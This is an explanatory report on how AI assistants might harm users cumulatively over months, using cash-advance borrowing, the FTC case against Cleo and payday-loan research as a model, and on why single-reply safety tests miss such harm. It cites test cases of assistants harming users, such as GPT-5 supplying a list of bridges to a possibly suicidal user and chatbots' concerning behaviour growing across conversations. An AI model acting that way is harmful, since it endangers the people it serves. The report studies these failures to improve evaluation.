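# Detecting cumulative harm to users of AI assistants when no single interaction is harmful

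## What is cumulative harm from an AI assistant, and why look at consumer credit?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary conversation. Developers check these programs for safety largely by scoring single replies. But many people use the same assistant for months, and harm that builds up over that time may not be visible in any one reply. Someone could end the year deeper in debt or more isolated even though a careful reviewer would have passed every answer.

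Cumulative harm is an outcome that is worse for the user than a stated baseline and results from many interactions, none of which a reviewer would judge harmful alone. The baseline is roughly what would have happened to the same person otherwise. This definition excludes many harms that people rightly worry about, such as an assistant telling someone to bet the rent on a horse, because that harm comes from a single reply, where a reviewer can catch it.

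This report uses separate terms for different lengths of use. An exchange is one message from the user and the assistant's reply. A session is an uninterrupted series of exchanges. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines a session in nearly the same way. A trajectory is the whole course of a person's use over weeks or months, together with changes in their circumstances. It includes circumstances because even a complete archive of someone's chats would leave out facts such as their bank balance.

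Mitchell and colleagues use the term "longitudinal effects" for impacts that grow, or only appear, as the period of use gets longer. In their example, a user mentions depressive thoughts. A reviewer can learn little about the risk from one mention in one session, but more from a trend across many sessions.

### Change is not yet harm

Good advice also changes people, and sometimes a lot. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write the messages they would send to an assistant about spending and investing. They put those messages to the model GPT-5.2 and simulated the lifetimes of people who did as it recommended. Virtually all of the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by the age of 30, whereas many of the real respondents, at every age, had put little aside. A monitoring system that flagged every large shift in a user's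 finances would flag these savers too. (The simulation left out decisions about managing credit, so it cannot settle whether advice on borrowing is equally sound.)

A claim of harm requires a judgement that the person is worse off, and a larger debt does not establish that by itself. A loan that repairs the car someone drives to work may leave them better off. Dependence, meaning reliance that leaves a person less able or less willing to manage without the assistant, requires the same judgement. Many people can no longer do long division without a calculator, but few would consider this a harm.

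The four outcomes that come up most often are debt, emotional dependence, loss of skill and isolation. This section follows debt. Emotional dependence can grow when someone turns to the assistant for comfort a little more each week. Skills can fade just as gradually if a person hands over work they used to do themselves, and isolation can set in if conversations with the assistant replace conversations with friends. Mitchell and colleagues sort long-run risks into four different groups. The socio-affective group includes loneliness and emotional dependence, and the cognitive group includes loss of skill. The epistemic group covers shifts in belief, including the reinforcement of delusions, and the clinical group covers mental illness and addictive use. None of the four is explicitly financial, which is a little odd because money is much easier to measure.

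### The payday example

Suppose a worker is paid every two weeks. One payday, after paying rent, she is $45 short of what she needs for the week, and she asks an assistant what to do. It suggests a $45 cash advance, a small loan that an app pays out immediately and takes back from her account on the next payday. She takes it, and it solves that week's problem.

Two weeks later the app debits $45 plus its fees from her wages. She needed that money for the new fortnight, so she is short again, by $45 plus the fees. She asks again and gets the same suggestion, which is again reasonable. From the second payday on, each advance mostly replaces what she lost to the last repayment.

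According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) against the company Cleo AI, Cleo's cheaper plan costs $5.99 a month, and a same-day payout costs at least $3.99 more. At these prices, she pays about $176 over a year of 26 paydays. That is nearly four times the sum she borrowed, even though she never owes more than $45 plus the current fees. Whether she is worse off depends on what she would have paid otherwise. If her bank would have charged her a $35 overdraft fee each time, she is well ahead.

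Some evidence suggests that people do borrow in this pattern. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes the same mechanism, in which repayment depletes the next paycheck and people borrow again to meet basic needs. It cites a 2024 study by the Center for Responsible Lending, in which 75% of borrowers had at least once taken an advance on the day of a repayment or the day after. The study's figure does not show how many did so repeatedly. The Center for Responsible Lending's *New data show apps multiply costs and financial insecurity for borrowers* summarises a later study that followed borrowers for a year from their first advance and found that, on average, they doubled how often they borrowed. According to the newsletter Fintech Business Weekly, that study used bank records from 5,000 users of a savings platform, and borrowing rose from about two advances a month to four.

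The center is an advocacy group, and it followed only people who had taken advances. Their borrowing may have risen because the advances drained their pay, or because people start using these apps when their finances are already getting worse. Either way, repeated small borrowing like that in the example is common among users of these apps. The studies do not establish that an assistant's suggestions cause it.

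### Assistants that already handle money

Many people now ask AI assistants about their finances. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month do so with ChatGPT alone. Choukhmane and colleagues cite industry surveys in which around half of adults in the US and the UK report using AI for financial guidance. *AI Opens a New Distribution Channel for Credit*, a report from the trade publication PYMNTS, states that 41% of consumers had used AI for managing finances and banking as of May 2026. Most of these figures come from firms with a stake in the market, and they combine questions about budgets and pensions with questions about borrowing. Far fewer people must be in the payday borrower's position, and nobody seems to have counted them.

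Assistants have also gained access to users' financial accounts. In May 2026 OpenAI let US subscribers on its Pro plan link their bank accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, a service that passes bank data to other apps. It extended the feature to users of the free version in October (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot move money. It can also store "financial memories", such as a loan the user still owes to their parents. Since September some paying users have also been able to connect their Experian credit report and score. The Next Web reports that Perplexity, a rival assistant, added links to checking, savings and credit card accounts through Plaid one day before OpenAI did.

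Companies also offer credit inside ChatGPT. Intuit's Credit Karma app there shows credit cards and loans chosen to fit the member's financial profile. Experian (2026), one of the large US credit bureaus, launched personal-loan shopping in ChatGPT in June and added credit cards in August. Experian told the website CardRates that it does not match the card offers within ChatGPT to the user's credit profile, and a user who wants to apply has to leave the chat. OpenAI says it plans to go further with Intuit, letting a user get a card recommendation, see the odds of approval, and then submit an application.

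A user's question about being short of cash, their bank balance and a loan offer can now all appear in one ChatGPT conversation. None of this shows that ChatGPT steers anyone toward an advance every payday.

Cleo comes closest to the example, because the same company runs the assistant and sells the advance. Its app listing describes Cleo as an AI money coach with more than 8 million users and advertises advances of up to $250 without interest or credit checks. Cleo's *Introducing Autopilot* describes a newer feature that analyzes years of a user's transactions, draws up a plan and proposes actions. At launch, these actions include a cash advance to help prevent an overdraft. The user has to confirm the advance, though Cleo intends the assistant to carry out such actions itself in future.

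The first goal Cleo's Autopilot supports is spending less than you earn, and the company writes that it refines the product on financial results and does not optimise for engagement alone. A year of repeated advances ought to count as a failure by that goal. But Cleo's examples of results also include "successful execution", which might count each of the year's 26 advances as a success.

### The case against Cleo

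In March 2025 the FTC announced that Cleo had agreed to pay $17 million to settle allegations that it deceived its customers. The FTC made three main claims in its complaint. Cleo advertised advances of up to $250 on one plan and $500 on the other, but most customers got less than $45 or $60, respectively. It promised the money "today" or "instantly", then charged between $3.99 and $9.99 for fast payment, which could still take until the next day. And until at least late 2023 it did not let customers with an outstanding advance cancel their subscriptions, so it kept charging them the monthly fee.

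The complaint also describes how the product works. Customers must link a bank account, and an AI scoring system uses the account data to decide whether to offer an advance and how much to offer. Customers learned the amount only after subscribing. Fees for fast payment have at times made up more than a third of Cleo's annual revenue.

The FTC's case against Cleo is not an example of cumulative harm from AI advice. The FTC did not allege that the assistant gave bad advice, or that customers' debts built up because they followed it. An investigator could check most of the charges against a single advertisement or screen. The cancellation charge comes closest, because those fees did accumulate each month, but the wrong was still an identifiable act, the refusal to cancel. If Cleo had advertised honestly and let every customer cancel, the FTC would have had no case on these grounds, and the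 borrower in the payday example could still have paid her $176.

### Why credit makes a useful model

App advances are a new form of consumer credit. US courts have treated them as credit in all 16 rulings counted by NCLC (2026), although providers have argued that an advance on wages is not a loan. Cleo's advance is among the products in those cases. Economists have studied consumer credit for decades, and three terms from that research will recur.

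- **Rollover** means extending a short loan by paying a fee instead of repaying it. If a $300 loan carries a $45 fee every two weeks, a borrower who rolls it over four times has paid $180 and still owes the $300, plus the next fee.
- **Revolving debt** is a credit card balance that the holder carries from month to month and pays interest on. Credit Karma's *Less Debt, More Clarity, and a Plan for Your Paycheck* puts the cost of card and personal-loan debt at roughly $1,400 a year for members who carry a balance.
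- **A credit file** is a credit bureau's record of a person's loans, balances, missed payments and defaults.

The payday borrower repays each advance and takes a new one. This is not strictly a rollover, but it affects her budget in much the same way.

Credit resembles the problem with assistants because each loan can be affordable and meet a real need, while the series of loans leaves the borrower worse off. Credit is also far easier to study. Its outcomes are sums of money that banks and bureaus routinely record, so researchers don't have to ask people how they feel they are doing. The records also run for years, so researchers can follow a borrower long after a loan has ended.

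Lenders' rules also help by creating comparison groups that nobody designed. Suppose a lender accepts every applicant who scores 600 or more. Applicants who score 599 and 601 are nearly alike, but only those with 601 get the loan. These are marginal borrowers, whom the lender only just accepts or only just rejects, and a later difference between the two groups is good evidence of the loan's effect. Economists have used such cut-offs to test whether short-term loans help or hurt borrowers, and the results vary by type of loan.

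The analogy has several weaknesses. The main one is that a loan is a contract with an amount, a date and a cost that a researcher can know, while advice has no such terms. A user may follow the advice, follow part of it or forget it. As Choukhmane and colleagues point out, the effect of advice depends both on its content and on how people change their behaviour in response. Even a full record of what an assistant recommended would not show how much of it the user acted on.

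Unlike lenders, AI assistants don't turn people away for having a credit score of 599. Anyone can use them, so researchers have no ready-made comparison group and must create one. The staggered release of ChatGPT's finance feature doesn't readily provide one, because paying subscribers got it before free users, and those two groups probably had different incomes to begin with.

An assistant also changes while people are using it. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* observes that consumer protection has mostly assumed that a product is fairly stable and that harm can be traced to it, and that neither assumption fits AI systems in finance because companies keep updating and retraining them. The assistant a borrower consulted in January may be running on a different model by June, even though her loan agreement hasn't changed.

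Debt is also the easiest of the four outcomes to study this way, though its records have gaps. A provider that runs no credit checks may also not report its advances to a credit bureau, in which case they would appear in bank transactions but not in the credit file. No such file exists for isolation or loss of skill, so researchers have to question or test users directly, starting before the change sets in.

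## Why do tests of single responses miss it?

In a single-response test, the tester writes a message that a user might send and records the assistant's reply. A judge, either a person or another AI model, scores the reply against written criteria. The reply passes if its score reaches a set threshold.

Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, describes a single-response test from the evaluation platform WeVal. The model is told to act as a therapist. A user mentions losing a job and asks for a list of tall bridges, and GPT-5 supplies it. The criteria include recognising possible suicidal intent, withholding the list and responding to the distress. Single-response tests are good at catching failures like this because one message and one reply contain all the evidence.

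Testers choose how much harm a reply can do and still pass. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), for example, passes a dialogue if its turns average at least 2.8 for safety and 2.5 for helpfulness, and looser cut-offs raised the pass rate of every model tested. A user can receive hundreds of replies that pass and still end up worse off, for at least four reasons.

### Small costs that add up

Suppose an assistant suggests each rollover to the borrower with the $300 loan and the $45 fee every two weeks, and the judge fails any reply that costs the user more than $60. Each suggestion costs her $45, so each one passes. After eight rollovers she has paid $360 in fees, more than she borrowed, and she still owes the $300.

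In symbols, let h(t) be the harm from exchange number t, let c be the threshold, and let L be a loss that anyone would call serious. Every exchange passes if

h(t) < c for every t from 1 to T,

and the user suffers a serious loss anyway if

h(1) + h(2) + … + h(T) > L.

With c at $60 and L at $300, both conditions hold from the seventh rollover, when the fees reach $315. (Counting the whole fee as harm is a simplification, because her alternatives might have cost more.)

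A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. To guarantee that advice given on 26 paydays a year costs the user less than $300 in total, the judge would have to fail any reply that costs them more than about $11.50. That would rule out telling someone to take a $20 taxi to a job interview. For a user who asks every day, the limit falls to 82 cents. The right threshold depends on how often the user will come back, which a judge can't tell from a single reply.

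### Is every step harmful, or only the series?

Each rollover fee is a small but real loss, but in other cases it is harder to find anything wrong with the individual steps. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week it seems sensible to take the money. At 1,000 he has $10 million but is in so much pain that he would give it all back to have the device switched off.

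Philosophers disagree about where he goes wrong. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that the steps do harm him. Suppose he tries the settings many times and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. The expected pain rises with each step, even if he can't feel the difference on any one occasion, and eventually another $10,000 isn't worth the added pain.

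Tenenbaum and Raffman disagree in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). They think each of the self-torturer's steps can be reasonable when he takes it, and that only the series is irrational. They call a fairly pain-free life a "vague project", which no single act completes or ruins. Writing a book is also a vague project, because the author has to write on many days but not on any particular one.

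This disagreement matters for testing. If every step does a little harm, as each rollover fee does, a precise enough judge could measure the harm in each reply and add it up. But if only the series is harmful, even a perfect judge would give every reply a harm score of zero, and the total would be zero. The formula above would also fail, because the harm would belong to the whole sequence rather than its parts.

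Isolation may be closer to this second case. Someone who talks to an assistant one evening instead of phoning a friend loses very little, and no single evening ends the friendship.

The philosophical dispute is still open. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the vague-projects account does not escape the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

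White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, proposes a standard that testers could use without settling the dispute. He would judge each choice against a plan that would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not the person adopted one. For the borrower, a reasonable plan might allow two rollovers and then require her to ask the lender about paying in instalments. A third suggestion to roll over would break that plan, even if it were worded exactly like the first. To apply this standard, the judge has to know how many times the assistant has already suggested a rollover.

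### When earlier replies have changed the user

So far each rollover has done the same $45 of harm. In practice, the harm a reply does depends on the user's state, which earlier replies help produce.

Suppose the borrower's wages exactly cover her other spending and she has $100 in her account. The first two fees leave her with $10. The third overdraws the account, and the bank charges her $35. The same advice now costs her $80, over the judge's $60 limit. The test would still pass it, because the prompt describes a user asking for the first time.

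The formula needs another term to allow for this. Write the harm from an exchange as h(r(t), s(t)), where r(t) is the reply and s(t) is the user's state, including her bank balance, her mood and what she can do unaided. The state then changes from one exchange to the next:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), r(t), e(t)).

Here e(t) is everything that happens outside the chat, such as a cut in her working hours. A single-response test measures only h(r, s(0)), the harm a response does to someone no earlier reply has affected.

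Earlier replies also influence what the user asks next. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, take this point from media research. People choose content that fits their interests, the content changes those interests, and the changed interests guide the next choice. Prompts to an assistant may work the same way. The borrower asks for help on the second payday partly because she followed the advice she got on the first. A tester who samples prompts one at a time would treat the two requests as unrelated.

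### Facts the judge doesn't have

Some of the missing facts about a user predate the first message. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference such facts make. They used an AI model to turn 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money into general questions, on themes such as managing debt and buying a home. They then put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

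The team then recruited people who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice and asked them to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 factors, including income and debt. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as a low income combined with isolation or chronic illness.

OpenAI's model o3 scored each reply twice on a seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile included, using the same scoring logic both times. For highly vulnerable clients, the average score fell from 5 ("safe") without the profile to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. For clients with medium vulnerability, the score fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For low-vulnerability clients, the score on financial advice rose slightly.

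A second experiment tested whether it would help if users supplied the missing facts themselves. The researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the prompt. The scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but the judge that saw the whole profile and the judge that didn't still differed by about one point. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than the ones that users said they would be most likely to mention, made no significant difference.

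The size of these gaps is uncertain because the judge was itself a model, and nobody checked its scores against those of human experts. A model that has just read about a client's debts and illness might mark a reply down simply because the profile sounds worrying. The same judge scored all three assistants on both subjects, so a bias in the judge would also produce the consistent pattern from which Kempermann and colleagues take some reassurance. The direction of the result is still believable, since "pay the fee" is clearly riskier advice for someone with no savings.

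A profile also describes a person at one moment. The borrower's January profile would be out of date by June, partly because of the advice she had followed.

### How often, and what goes unsaid

An assistant can harm a user even when the content of its replies is fine. Morrin lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can develop without any overtly unsafe text. An hour of pleasant conversation at three in the morning is fine once, but if it happens every night, the user loses sleep, and a reviewer would find nothing in the replies to correct.

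Timing also matters in Mitchell and colleagues' example of depressive thoughts. Ten mentions in one conversation produce about as much text as ten mentions spread over ten weekly sessions, so a judge needs the dates to tell the two cases apart.

Omission is also hard to see in a single reply. Li and colleagues compare it to a social media feed in which every post is acceptable but the range of views stays narrow. In the payday case, 26 replies might each suggest an advance, and none might mention that she could ask the lender to let her pay in instalments. No reply can cover every option, so a judge would be right not to fail any single reply for leaving this one out. Testers could require every reply to list the alternatives, but users would probably learn to skip the list.

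### The case for testing trajectories

Several groups of researchers have concluded that safety testing should follow people's use over time. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identifies three faults in current tests: they look at fixed replies, assume that all users are the same, and measure what a model does but not how it affects people. The last fault would remain even in a very long test with detailed user profiles. For instance, a judge can identify manipulative language in a reply, but this doesn't show that the language changed anyone's decision.

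Ibrahim and colleagues argue that once experiments with people have tied a pattern in the replies to a harm, testers can go back to checking for that pattern automatically. Mitchell and colleagues also put human experiments first. They propose treating the model as an intervention and using the tools of the behavioural sciences to measure its effects on people.

Li and colleagues call the problem "trajectory neglect". They argue that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They give three reasons why these harms are hard to see. First, no single event attracts attention. Second, causes are hard to separate, since loneliness may lead a person to use an assistant more, rather than result from that use. Third, measuring these harms requires choosing an outcome, a duration and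 a baseline, which a test of one output largely avoids.

The thesis is that finding no bad replies in a sample doesn't show that an assistant is safe for sustained use. The rollover sum is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show that the harm is common. All three papers argue for a kind of research without measuring a cumulative harm themselves, and Li and colleagues say they are identifying mechanisms to investigate.

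The main objection they consider is that such studies are expensive and could delay useful products. They answer that the amount of evidence required should depend on the tool's role, so a tool for one isolated task would need much less than a permanent personal adviser. This seems right, although people use ChatGPT in both roles.

Training can also miss cumulative harm. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, point out that developers train assistants largely on people's judgements, made within a single session, of which reply is better. Regret or progress toward a goal may appear only weeks later, when it is hard to work out which of many replies caused it, so training relies on signals that arrive quickly, such as approval.

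### Are longer tests enough?

Developers and researchers already test whole conversations, which catches failures that tests of single replies miss. Morrin reports that OpenAI ran a 40-turn evaluation on suicide and self-harm in 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more consistent.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a model play users with conditions such as depression or mania and try to elicit unsafe behaviour from nine chatbots. Across 810 conversations of at most ten turns, the chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis.

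Scoring a whole conversation raises a separate problem, because an average can hide low scores at a critical moment. In one scenario in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a 17-year-old discloses self-harm. GPT-4o's score for detecting the crisis averaged 6.76 but fell as low as 3.6 during the early disclosures. Scores near the end of conversations were routinely 9 or 10, which raised the averages. Morrin therefore wants evaluators to assess the dialogue as a whole and also report how it develops turn by turn.

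Whole conversations seem easier to judge consistently. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), a safety system and human annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained risk, but less well on which turn the risk first appeared in.

*SKG-Eval* (2026) formally requires a whole-dialogue evaluator to detect cases in which the latest reply looks acceptable alone but the sequence of replies does not. It also requires that a conversation's length alone not raise or lower the overall score. That is sensible for comparing the quality of two conversations, but it could be a mistake for measuring cumulative harm. Eight $45 fees are worse than one, but a score that corrected for length might rate them the same.

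Current tests are also short. Those Morrin describes run 5 to 40 turns, while harmful spirals often take hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Longer tests could narrow that gap, but each would still be one continuous conversation. The payday borrower has 26 short sessions, two weeks apart, so a 40-turn test would cover one of her paydays in detail and none of the others. Mitchell and colleagues name other differences between months of use and a long conversation, including changes in the user's goals and events in the rest of their life.

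More fundamentally, these tests don't measure what happens in people's lives. The users in the 810 conversations were all simulated, so the tests couldn't show whether the conversations led to lost sleep or debt. Transcripts from real users would help, but Morrin warns that clinicians can't reliably judge a person's mental state from text, because people in very different states can write similar things. He proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behaviour. He also proposes linking donated transcripts to health records where people consent.

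A tester could also join the borrower's 26 sessions into one transcript with dates. A competent judge would probably notice that the assistant had suggested an advance every time. The judge still wouldn't know how often she took the advice, or what those paydays would have cost her without it.

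## Harmful compared with what?

Write the payday borrower's debt at the end of the year as Y(1) if she uses the assistant and Y(0) if she doesn't. The assistant's effect on her is

Y(1) − Y(0).

If a user would owe $900 after a year with the assistant and $800 after the same year without it, the assistant's effect is $100 of extra debt. Statisticians call these two figures potential outcomes, and only one of them can happen. If she uses the assistant, nobody can observe the $800. Giving it up for the following year wouldn't reveal that figure either, because her savings and habits would have changed, partly from using the assistant.

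Researchers address this problem by studying groups. The average effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the group, which equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0). Those two averages can come from different people, as long as the two groups are otherwise alike. Random assignment makes large groups alike, on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

### Five baselines

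"Without the assistant" can mean several things, and each answers a different question.

| Compared with | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The user's own past | Has the user's situation changed since they started? |
| People who don't use the assistant | Do users and non-users end up in different situations? |
| No access to any assistant | Would the user be better off with no AI assistant at all? |
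| The user's next-best substitute | Is the user better off with this assistant than with whatever they would turn to instead? |
| The same assistant with one feature changed | Does this feature leave users better or worse off? |

A legislator considering a ban would want to know how people fare with no assistant, and someone choosing between two apps would want to know how people fare with each. A developer deciding which design to ship needs a comparison that changes only one feature, because learning that the whole product adds $150 to the average user's debt doesn't show which part to fix. The developer could give half of its users the current assistant and the other half a version that, after two advances in a row, suggests asking about paying in instalments. Li and colleagues recommend comparisons like this, which vary one response policy or memory practice and keep other features similar.

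Comparing two versions of an assistant would only identify the less harmful one, and both might leave users worse off than having no assistant would.

### One rise in debt, three answers

Suppose 20,000 people apply to use a new money assistant, and the company admits half of them by lottery. (The numbers here are invented.) The people admitted, the people turned away, and a third group who never applied all owe $4,000 on average at the start. A year later, the people admitted owe $5,200 on average, the people turned away owe $5,050, and those who never applied owe only $4,300.

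Comparing users with their own past gives an estimate of $1,200 in debt caused by the assistant. Comparing them with people who never applied gives $900, and comparing them with the lottery losers gives $150. With groups this large and a fair lottery, $150 is the best estimate of the average effect.

The before-and-after figure is too high because the lottery losers' debt rose by $1,050 without the assistant. Perhaps rents went up or employers cut hours. The users would have faced the same events anyway, so only the remaining $150 is due to the assistant. A before-and-after comparison can also understate the harm. If people sign up in their worst month, many will recover no matter what the assistant tells them, and a useless product will appear to have helped.

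The gap between users and people who never applied splits in a similar way:

$5,200 − $4,300 = ($5,200 − $5,050) + ($5,050 − $4,300) = $150 + $750.

The $750 is a difference between two groups that both went without the assistant, so the assistant can't have caused it. Some of it may be due to selection, meaning that people who seek help with money differ from those who don't, for example in how steady their income is. Some may be due to reverse causation, meaning that growing debt leads people to use the assistant. Someone who loses shifts in January may start asking about cash advances in February. Choosing non-users with the same starting debt didn't remove either problem, because the two groups' debts were on different paths.

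Selection can also make a product look better than it is. This often happens in lending, because lenders turn down the riskiest applicants. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, note that applicants rejected by UK payday lenders typically had lower incomes and worse credit histories than those accepted. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore be biased in favor of the loans, so the researchers compared applicants just above and just below the lenders' cut-off scores.

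The $150 measures the effect of having the assistant rather than none only if the lottery losers used no assistant. If most of them used ChatGPT instead, it measures the effect of having this assistant rather than ChatGPT. A company can't stop people from using its rivals, so in real experiments, researchers often have to pay some people to give up a product or encourage others to start using it.

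### Does Debt Assistant save people $232 a month?

Credit Karma's AI tool, Debt Assistant, draws up a plan for consolidating a member's debts and shows loan offers with it. The company advertises that members save an average of $232 a month when they use it to find a better offer. According to a footnote, the average covers only people for whom the tool found a better loan, meaning one that cut their interest costs or "lowered their monthly payment".

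The word "lowered" implies a comparison with what each member was paying before. There is no control group. Some of these members were probably already shopping for a cheaper loan and would have found one elsewhere, so part of the saving would probably have happened anyway.

The average also leaves out anyone who used the tool and saved nothing, or who took a loan and ended up paying more. Because it includes only people who saved, it will be positive no matter how the others did.

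A lower monthly payment isn't necessarily a saving either. Suppose someone is repaying a $10,000 debt over three years at 20% interest, at about $372 a month. If they refinance at 18% over six years, the payment drops to about $228, and by the footnote's definition they save $144 a month. But the total interest rises from about $3,400 to $6,400.

This could affect the headline figure a good deal. Credit Karma reports that members who wanted to reduce their total interest saved an average of $178 a month, and those who wanted lower monthly payments saved $314. If the $232 is a weighted average of these two groups, about 40% of the members it covers wanted lower payments. The $178 and $314 come from members who took out a loan in March 2026, so they can't show whether those members later ran their card balances up again.

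Credit Karma does compare its service with an alternative in one claim. It says that members who take out a personal loan through its platform save an average of 30% on interest compared with borrowing elsewhere. That is a more useful baseline, but the company doesn't explain in either footnote how it calculated the figure.

Debt Assistant may still help people, since swapping card debt for a cheaper loan is often sensible. But the $232 doesn't estimate the tool's effect on its users.

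### What people do instead

When a product disappears, its users still have the problem that led them to it. Several US states have banned payday loans, which lets economists see what borrowers do next.

*Consumer Borrowing After Payday Loan Bans* (Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff, 2016) compared changes in borrowing in three states that introduced bans with changes elsewhere. The share of households using payday loans fell by 2.8 percentage points, and the share using pawnshops rose by 1.6 points. The share using any of the high-cost loans tracked (payday, pawnshop or rent-to-own) did not detectably change. Households didn't shift to credit cards, which would usually have been cheaper. Banks closed slightly more customers' accounts (up 0.2 points), which suggests more overdrafts, because repeated overdrawing is the usual reason for a closure.

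The closure result is statistically weak, and it had faded by the next survey in 2013. Without Arizona, by far the largest of the three states, the estimates are indistinguishable from zero. The lowest-income borrowers replaced less of what they lost, so the bans may have reduced their high-cost borrowing.

Evidence from a wider set of law changes also points to overdrafts. Morgan, Strain and Seblani, in *How Payday Credit Access Affects Overdrafts and Other Outcomes*, found that bounced checks and banks' overdraft fee income rose after bans. A bounced check cost about $50, half to the bank and half to the merchant, while a $100 payday loan cost $15, so the loan was cheaper for someone about to bounce a check. Other borrowers may have fallen behind on existing debts. Desai and Elliehausen (2017), in *The effect of state bans of payday lending on consumer credit delinquencies*, studied late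 payments in Georgia, North Carolina and Oregon after those states restricted payday lending. They found small changes, though Gathergood and colleagues cite the study as evidence that borrowers miss payments after a ban.

The evidence is mixed, so it isn't safe to assume that a borrower denied one loan will take a worse one. *Payday borrowing and household outcomes* reports that households that lost access to payday loans in states where the loans were illegal bounced 17% fewer checks and spent 3% more. In the UK, Gathergood and colleagues found that getting a payday loan led people to take on more of other kinds of credit.

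The comparison is difficult partly because a ban can also change the substitutes. In *Competition in a Consumer Loan Market*, Melzer and Morgan (2012) found that banks and credit unions reduced their overdraft limits and fees where payday loans were prohibited, and they infer that banks bounced checks they would otherwise have covered. A rise in bounced checks after a ban may therefore reflect the banks' behaviour as well as the borrowers'.

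The same caution applies to assistants. If the payday borrower lost access to hers, she might search the web and find an advertisement for the same $45 advance. She might also phone her sister. A trial that takes an assistant away from a few thousand people can measure what those people do, but it can't show what would happen if everyone lost access at once, because it leaves advertisements, rival assistants and relatives as they were.

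### Harmed by one app when another would have done the same

Substitutes also make it harder to say what counts as harm. Suppose apps A and B offer the borrower the same $45 advance on the same terms. She uses A for a year and pays $176. If A had turned her down, she would have paid B the same amount. If neither app had existed, she would have cut back for a week and paid nothing. If we compare each app only with the other, neither makes her worse off, even though she is $176 poorer than she would have been without them.

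Philosophers call this the problem of pre-emption. In one version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. On the most widely accepted account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so this account implies that Alice did not harm him, which is hard to believe.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn that account into a formula. They compare an action with a default action, such as giving no treatment:

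harm = max(0, U(default) − U(actual)).

U is how well off the person is. Since nobody can observe the outcome under the default, the calculation averages over what it might have been, using a model of cause and effect. For pre-emption, it counts only the action's direct effect. It holds fixed that Eve didn't steal the clubs, and works out what Bob would have had if Alice hadn't stolen them either. For the apps, it holds fixed that B lent nothing, so A harmed the borrower by $176.

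Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also conclude that pre-emption cases involve harm, but they use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up below the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation also lets some facts be held fixed, as with Eve. They object that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose which causal paths to count, which gives whoever builds the model too much freedom. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition is impractical to compute except in simple models, and sometimes implies harm where there is none.

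Whether something counts as harm depends on the default level. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. This harms a waiter in the US, where waiters count on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Similarly, an assistant that never mentions instalments harms the borrower if she is entitled to the standard of a competent adviser, but merely fails to help her if she is entitled only to an answer to her question. Beckers and colleagues offer no general rule for setting the default, and they regard this flexibility as a strength. For a developer, it means someone has to choose the standard, preferably before seeing the results.

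These definitions help decide who owes the borrower $176, but they don't show that closing A would save her money, since she would go to B instead. A trial that removed only A would show no effect, while one that removed both would show the full $176. If products are close copies of each other, comparing each one only with its rivals could therefore make them all look harmless.

### An average of zero

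Suppose an assistant leaves 200 of its 1,000 users $600 deeper in debt and leaves another 600 users $200 better off. The remaining 200 see no change. Total gains and total losses are both $120,000, so the average effect is zero, although one user in five has been harmed.

Richens and colleagues use the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients to show why the average may not be enough. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, but half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have lived without any treatment, so it harms 10% of patients, while treatment 1 harms nobody. They say doctors consistently prefer treatment 1.

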